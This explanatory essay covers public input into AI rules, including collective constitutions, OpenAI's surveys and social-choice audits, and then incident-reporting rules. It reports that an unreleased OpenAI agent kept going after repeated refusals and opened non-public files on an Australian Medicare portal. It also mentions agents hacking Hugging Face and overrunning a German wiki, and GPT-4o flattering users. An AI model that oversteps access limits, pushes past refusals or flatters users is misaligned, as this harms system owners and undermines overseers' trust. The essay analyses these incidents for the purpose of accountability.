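In 2022 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, introduced a training method called constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human raters with a written list of principles. This list was a convenient place to put public input. The model writes two answers, and another model judges which better fits a principle from the list. Those judgements then train a reward model in the usual way. Anthropic's staff had written the list, drawing on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

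In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to write a constitution for a chatbot. Saffron Huang and colleagues described the experiment in a 2024 paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*. A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults who had some familiarity with AI and were roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. They voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

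They did this on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. It was earlier used for vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, as Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues note in *AI-Voyager* (2026). Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to one another, which removes a common source of quarrels. The software records the votes as a table of 1s, −1s and 0s, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then finds the two combinations of statements that best capture the differences between people and uses them to plot everyone on a flat map. People who vote alike appear close together, whatever their age or party, and the software then looks for clusters.

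Polis can then look for statements that every cluster supports. If $n_g$ people in group $g$ voted on a statement and $a_g$ of them agreed, its score is

$$\prod_g \frac{a_g + 1}{n_g + 2}.$$

The score is the product of the groups' approval rates, so a low rate in any group pulls it down. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with only a few votes from getting an extreme score. Suppose the software finds groups of 700 and 300 people, and everyone votes on two statements.

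| | Approval in larger group | Approval in smaller group | Approval overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Second statement | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

The first statement would win an ordinary vote, but the second wins on Polis. A large majority therefore cannot simply impose its views.

Participants in the experiment fell into two groups of opinion. Anthropic's team removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible. From the rest, it took those with the highest consensus scores, combined similar ones and reworded them to suit the training method. About half the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

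Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge and gave similar answers to political questions. People who used them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test that covers nine social characteristics, including disability and physical appearance.

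This is reasonable evidence that a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it less useful, but weaker evidence about how the public would settle a dispute. One group tended to want the AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, while the other wanted individual liberty to come first. Neither statement was included in the constitution because neither had support from both groups. A chatbot still has to respond when a user asks about vaccine mandates or gun control, so the developer had to decide how it should handle the questions that divide people most.

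Anthropic chose not to put the public constitution into its product, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company published a new and much longer constitution, which its own staff had written with comments from outside experts. The thousand Americans in the experiment had supplied information and, on one point, changed the goal, but they had no right to be consulted again.

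### OpenAI's grants and its survey

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outside teams ten grants of $100,000 each to experiment with ways of letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The company said from the start that, for the time being, it did not intend the results to be binding.

The winners tried very different methods. One team, now called the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about divisive requests, such as one for advice on abortion. The chatbot asked each person what they would want the adviser to pay attention to, and participants then judged whether one of the resulting values was wiser than another in that situation. About 89% felt that the process had represented them well. It produced a map of values that a developer could train a model on. In January 2024 OpenAI reported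 on the ten projects and set up a team to continue the work. Several projects had found that people's views changed often, sometimes from day to day, which agrees with the later findings on kidney patients.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec, though the company did not claim that it yet reflected a broad range of views. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gave a fuller account that August. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

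Participants, who did not read the Spec, each saw between five and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

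The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, as such figures usually do, random ranking would score 50%. The ranking model had also learned from earlier human preferences, so some of its agreement with participants may come from that training rather than from the Spec. The Spec also leaves much room for interpretation. OpenAI's example is the instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum".

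OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and made proposals, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The second method would not work for a million people, however, because a researcher could not read all their comments.

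OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept. The Spec arranges its rules in a hierarchy, and OpenAI said it was less likely to change those near the top. The company clarified the Spec's wording on political content, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. It did not adopt two other things participants favoured, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) identifies as erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences.

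Participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views. The study led to changes in the Model Spec but did not measure whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed. The model's behaviour can differ greatly from the Spec, which already discouraged flattery when GPT-4o was flattering millions of people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". On Arnstein's ladder it is consultation, though more careful than most, because OpenAI published the data and some of its reasons for rejecting proposals.

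### Communities that trained an image model

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in Montreal on software that generates pictures of streets and squares. Over two years, the project worked with 30 community organisations, whose members named 634 concepts that mattered to them in a public space. The project reduced these to six criteria, collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and used the comparisons to retrain the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

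In a later workshop, residents made 2,100 judgements about pictures from the retrained model and the original. They favoured the retrained model in 700, favoured the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The retrained model was therefore the choice in 70% of the decisive judgements but only a third of the total. Mushkani thinks cities should treat the neutral answers as a sign that the matter needs discussion, rather than force them into a preference. Training a reward model on only the 1,000 decisive judgements would leave out the fact that people were neutral more than half the time.

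The communities supplied the criteria as well as the readings, and their answers demonstrably changed the model. It helped that the stakes were low, that the participants belonged to organisations in one city, and that no company had a product to protect.

### A vote at every stage

Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the public about the rules for a model's answers after they had decided to build the model, chosen its training data and picked the tests it had to pass. Bachmann and colleagues argue that all of these are collective decisions, which developers now make on everyone's behalf, and they match each with a type of vote that social choice theorists have studied.

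| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to build the system, and which tests it must pass | Vote for a set of tests; take the median of people's preferred thresholds |
| Training data | The mix of sources, and what to exclude | Divide the total according to people's preferences |
| Labelling | What to do when annotators disagree | Vote on a label, or keep the whole spread of answers |
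| Design | How to trade accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation | Vote among workable designs, or let groups veto some |
| Alignment | Which principles go into a constitution | Vote for a set of principles |
| Release | Whether the system has passed its tests | A separate decision, if the results are unclear |
| Use | Which sources and principles guide its answers | Rules agreed in advance |

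A live vote on every answer would be far too slow, so at the last stage the public could only set principles beforehand.

The choice of method can change the result considerably. Suppose 60 people approve of one set of five principles, 40 approve of a different five, and the constitution has room for only five. Choosing the principles with the most approvals would take all five from the majority. Polis would take none of them, because each has the support of only one group. A proportional rule would take three from the majority and two from the minority. Bachmann and colleagues complain that collective constitutional AI came with no formal guarantees of this kind. But two principles in a proportional constitution may contradict each other, and the model would then have to choose between them.

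Bachmann and colleagues also propose a way to judge a finished system from the outside. They treat it as a social choice function, which is a rule that takes people's preferences and selects an outcome. If $X$ is a user's request and $P_1, \dots, P_n$ are the stated preferences of the $n$ people or groups with a stake in the answer, the system's answer is

$$Y = f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n).$$

One example is a chatbot that helps school pupils choose a degree. The education authorities want it to mention both public and private institutions, parents want it to include scholarships, and eight universities each want it to promote their own interests. A pupil who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot lists three computer science degrees.

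Theorists judge such functions by axioms, or properties that a good rule should have. Anonymity requires the function to treat everybody's preferences alike. A chatbot can meet this requirement by ignoring everyone equally, so Bachmann and colleagues put more weight on an axiom called participation, which holds that stating a preference should never leave a person worse off. If $Y \succeq_i Z$ means that person $i$ likes $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, then

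$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) \succeq_i f(X, P_1, \dots, P_{i-1}, P_{i+1}, \dots, P_n).$$

The right-hand side is the answer the system would have given without person $i$'s input. Software can fail this test if it uses what people reveal for some other purpose. For example, the chatbot might learn that parents worry about money and then recommend whichever college offers them a loan.

A language model will never satisfy an axiom perfectly, so an auditor would count violations. She could run the chatbot on 1,000 requests, with and without the parents' preferences, and count how often the parents prefer the answer produced without them. She could also leave out everyone's preferences. If people like that answer better, consulting them has made things worse. Over many requests, she could check whether the chatbot keeps leaving out a small university with a suitable course, which a single answer would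 not reveal.

Nobody has yet run such an audit on a real system. Parents cannot read thousands of pairs of answers, and Bachmann and colleagues expect another model to infer people's choices from a short statement of their preferences. The auditor would then depend on how well that model predicted parents' choices, just as OpenAI depended on how well its ranking model applied the Spec. If parents checked a random sample, the auditor would at least learn how often the model was wrong.

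Arrow's theorem also means that no method of combining votes can have every desirable property, so someone has to choose which ones to give up. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to settle these questions too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. But they leave the developer out of the set of stakeholders because it ultimately decides what $f$ is. Their audit could show that a company ignores the public but could not make it stop.

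### How often participation reaches the model

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is the best available overview of participatory projects, with 131 collected from public documents. To be included, a project had to document a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions about an AI system. The table shows the stages at which they could do so, and many projects appear at more than one stage.

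| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Participation is therefore most common before developers build the model and after they finish it. This may be partly sensible, since a patient can say what a hospital's software should achieve without having a view on how to train it. But engineers usually make the choices in between alone, and some of these, such as how much weight to give a user's thumbs-up, can matter as much as the goal.

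Mushkani did not count how many projects gave participants a binding decision. The closest category is co-governance, which covers three projects, or about 2%. That probably understates how many gave participants real power, because communities led 39 others, and some of those communities may control their systems outright. Mushkani classed another 22 as participatory governance, which can mean anything from an oversight board to a public register with a feedback form.

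The map is also not a random sample. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German for public, civic and humanitarian projects, so the map provides little evidence about commercial chatbots. It was also meant to exclude projects that gave participants no real influence, so the share with binding power could well be smaller among all projects that call themselves participatory.

### The argument over the final say

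Developers have a serious case for making the final decision about how their models behave. Participants in OpenAI's survey saw one request at a time. Someone may see nothing wrong with a single persuasive leaflet written for young farmers, but a political campaign could order ten million different leaflets, one for each voter, and nothing in the survey would have alerted participants to that danger. OpenAI's reviewers could also consider whether a model can tell what a user intends, which participants had no way of knowing. The company adds that a thousand people is a very small sample. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week and concluded that no single default could suit them all.

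The flattery episode seems to give the developers only limited support. It happened when OpenAI gave more weight to what users liked, and the company concluded that interpreting their feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". But thumbs-up ratings are a poor test of whether people can govern a chatbot. Users who approved of a flattering answer were enjoying a compliment, and nobody had asked them whether chatbots should flatter people. OpenAI also made the final decision to release the update, despite some testers' doubts. Its control over the release did not prevent the mistake, although it allowed a quick reversal.

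The argument about hidden risks has a similar weakness. Participants did not consider mass persuasion because the survey's design gave them no occasion to. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked again. The company acknowledges that people would need more context and time to deliberate before it made more consequential changes.

There is a little evidence on how non-experts handle harder material. Gaikwad and colleagues built a public tool for reading and redrafting proposed laws on AI, and watched 24 newcomers to the subject use it on two bills. When asked what they would change, participants mostly asked what the bills covered, how licensing and data retention would work, and who would enforce the rules. These are good questions that legislators sometimes fail to answer. But participants rarely opened the sources behind the tool's explanations, so they would have been easy to mislead.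 The study was small, and it does not show whether a larger group could have agreed on new wording.

Critics of the developers begin by asking who holds power. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a few people now make choices that affect whole societies, and that developers can easily cite technical requirements to justify disregarding public opinion. They say a system that takes no public input is arguably a more extreme form of dictatorship than a rule that always follows one voter. The record so far gives this criticism some support. Anthropic took one principle from a thousand people, and OpenAI clarified a passage but declined two of the changes participants wanted. In both cases, the public had the most influence where it already agreed with the company.

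That pattern does not prove bad faith, since a company with sensible rules would also find that most people agreed with them. None of these programmes has produced the case that would distinguish the two, in which the public clearly wanted something the company did not, understood the risks, and got its way. Nobody has built a widely used chatbot under public control, so critics have no example of one that turned out better.

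A company could give up part of the final say without putting every decision to a vote. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public agree on tests and minimum scores before development begins, and that the developer release the system only if it passes. If the public had set a limit on flattery in this way, OpenAI would have had to build a test for it before April 2025, and good ratings from users could not have outweighed a failure. After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release even when users' ratings look good, but it kept the power to decide when that reason applies.

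## Reporting delays and the public's power to correct AI systems, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days, partly because users could see the flattery. People cannot see what a model does while a company is training or testing it, so they learn of a failure at that stage only if somebody tells them. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and Australians heard about it 97 days later.

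The model was working as an agent, able to take actions such as visiting websites. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had set it to study public spending on medicine, and it kept going after repeated refusals. It ended up in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records.

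### Ninety-seven days

On 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events day by day. It uses Australian time, so it dates the breach to early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
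|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has a record of the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |
| OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 6 October | 12 |

The longest delay was between the breach and its discovery. OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed old training incidents after the news that its agents had hacked the American technology firm Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Without the Hugging Face incident, the record might have stayed unread for longer. Services Australia had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime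 minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted an investigation to find out why.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, so OpenAI waited at least 29 days before emailing a mailbox where members of the public can report security problems. Staff at Services Australia opened the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the problem on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. This was 88 days after the breach and at least 34 days after OpenAI had documented it.

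The government added two weeks to the delay. Officials rated the incident as low in impact, which may help explain why news of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Albanese said the government had released the facts as soon as it could, but some officials clearly wanted a say in when the public would find out.

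At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had also been slow to disclose another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company said in a statement, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI.

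### Deadlines that start when someone notices

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that it was up to them whether to report a breach like OpenAI's, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
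|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A high-risk system causes a "serious incident", such as a death | A "critical safety incident" with one of the most powerful models | Much the same as in California |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
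| Start | In effect 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Is the public told? | Article 73 doesn't require it | Only through anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 | Only through the office's yearly reports |

The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered any of these reporting requirements. Article 73 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and only when they harm people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California's definition covers deaths and injuries, catastrophes, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that reads unpublished health statistics does not obviously fit either definition. The closest match is in the EU's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, where a voluntary code of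 practice asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

Suppose the laws had applied anyway, and that the government had again taken 14 days to tell the public.

| Rule | OpenAI's report due | Public told after |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 97 days |
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 83 days |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 71 days |
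| Immediately on discovery | 12 August | 68 days |

Reporting the breach as soon as someone noticed it would still have left more than two-thirds of the delay, because a reporting deadline starts only then. Such deadlines may also discourage companies from searching their records, since they only have to report what they find. A duty to search would do more to shorten the delay. If OpenAI had been required to check each agent's activity within a week and report any breach within 72 hours, the public would have known after 24 days.

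Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine how agents get their results as well as whether they succeed. A test that scored only the answers could have given the Medicare agent a perfect score.

Who receives the report also matters. California's emergency office would have received a report about an intrusion in Canberra, but the deadline itself would not have obliged OpenAI to warn the agency whose portal was exposed.

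### What Australia could make OpenAI do

Albanese announced on 10 November that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which he said included mandatory reporting. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), however, the recommendations say only that the government should "consider" mandatory, time-limited reports. They also ask officials to explore legal protection for companies that report promptly, and a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The government did not publish the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

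The government also promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and plans to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027. By the time the bill becomes law, companies may be testing very different agents, and corrections based on old information may not fix the current problems. Wiener's argument from speed also applies here, because a regulator with the power to stop a system still has to learn in time that it should.

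Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately, monitors training more closely and is rechecking its agents' tests back to November 2025. These changes came much faster than Robodebt's correction, but the company chose them and can reverse them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

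Australia has some power over AI companies. CNA reports that the government refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. But it also wants their investment, which gives it a reason to be careful. One influential view is pessimistic about how long governments will keep both the power and the incentive to side with the public.

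### Why institutions respond to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power.

They first explain why large institutions serve people at all. People deliberately put pressure on institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices, soldiers who will obey orders, and most of the population to tolerate it. A ruler who treats people badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes, or police who refuse to fire on a crowd.

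AI may then take over more of the work. An employer who replaces staff with cheaper software has an ordinary business reason, and one who refuses may lose customers to a competitor. Ministries and armies face similar pressure. Institutions can come to need people less without anyone intending it.

In an invented example, taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's income. If half the workforce strikes for a month, the government loses 30% of that month's income, and many trains and hospitals stop. Years later, AI does most of the work, wage taxes supply only 10% of the government's income, and taxes on a few AI companies supply most of the rest. The same strike now costs the government 5% of the month's income, and most services keep running. The strikers are as angry as before, but the gain of their correction, measured in lost income, is a sixth of what it was.

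Elections might continue throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues expect deliberate controls to weaken too. A government that doesn't need its citizens has less reason to respect an election result it dislikes, and citizens who rely on AI for news and advice may find it harder to judge what the government is doing.

The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and persuasion, win rules that let AI replace more people, and profit further. Kulveit and colleagues think this positive feedback could continue until people could no longer reverse it. Testing one system at a time would not reveal the problem, because every system could be doing what its owner asked.

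### Would people lose their leverage?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI will displace people. They argue that new technology spreads only as fast as organisations can change, which usually takes decades, and that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI. If they are right, employers will still need people, and societies will have time to adjust.

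The slow pace of change is a weaker objection to an argument about gradual loss than to one about a sudden takeover. The claim about new work is a stronger objection, because leverage depends on how hard people are to replace, not on how many there are. A few hundred air traffic controllers, for example, can close a country's airports. But supervisors keep such leverage only if their absence would matter, and the absence of Bainbridge's out-of-practice operators might not matter much.

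Researchers also dispute whether depending on the public makes governments responsive. Oil states are the nearest historical test, since a government funded by oil depends less on taxpayers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken oil profits away from foreign companies.

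If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters a great deal who collects the income from AI. A country's starting point also matters. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states are an imperfect comparison because even the richest still needed soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do most of their work.

Pensioners seem to be a simpler counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments are often afraid to cut their pensions, largely because they vote. This suggests votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because pensioners live among workers who are their children and expect to grow old themselves, and nobody has seen how a democracy treats its citizens when hardly any of them are needed as workers.

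People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies. If they also have AI advisers that reliably serve them, they could live on the profits and get early warning of any loss of control. This would work for people who own enough, as long as courts protect their shares. But if a small group owns most of the AI, the result is closer to the concentration of power that Wiener feared from Dubarle's machine. Kulveit and colleagues would then be wrong that humanity as a whole loses power, but most people would still lose theirs.

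### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that governments would become less responsive to their citizens after wages fell as a share of national income, most of all where governments depend least on citizens' work and taxes. The fall in wages would not settle the matter by itself, because both sides could accept it. But if strikes and elections went on changing policy as often as before, that would count strongly against the argument.

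Political scientists have a way to measure how responsive government is to the public. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed American policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They reported in 2014 that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect once they accounted for those of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Researchers would need to measure responsiveness before AI replaces many workers, or they might blame AI for low responsiveness that existed before.

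Australia's promised law will provide a smaller piece of evidence. If the government passed binding deadlines over the companies' objections and then fined a company, that would show that voters can still act against AI firms through the state. So far the law is a weak test, because the companies currently support mandatory reporting. If the bill lost its penalties after threats to withdraw investment, that would suggest the opposite, although older industries have won similar concessions without AI.

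Public agencies could also test how much they depend on AI by switching it off for a week each year and seeing whether their staff can still do the work. If they can, ministers are free to reject a supplier's terms or obey a court order to stop the system. Otherwise, the agency will have to hire and train people before ministers can safely do either.
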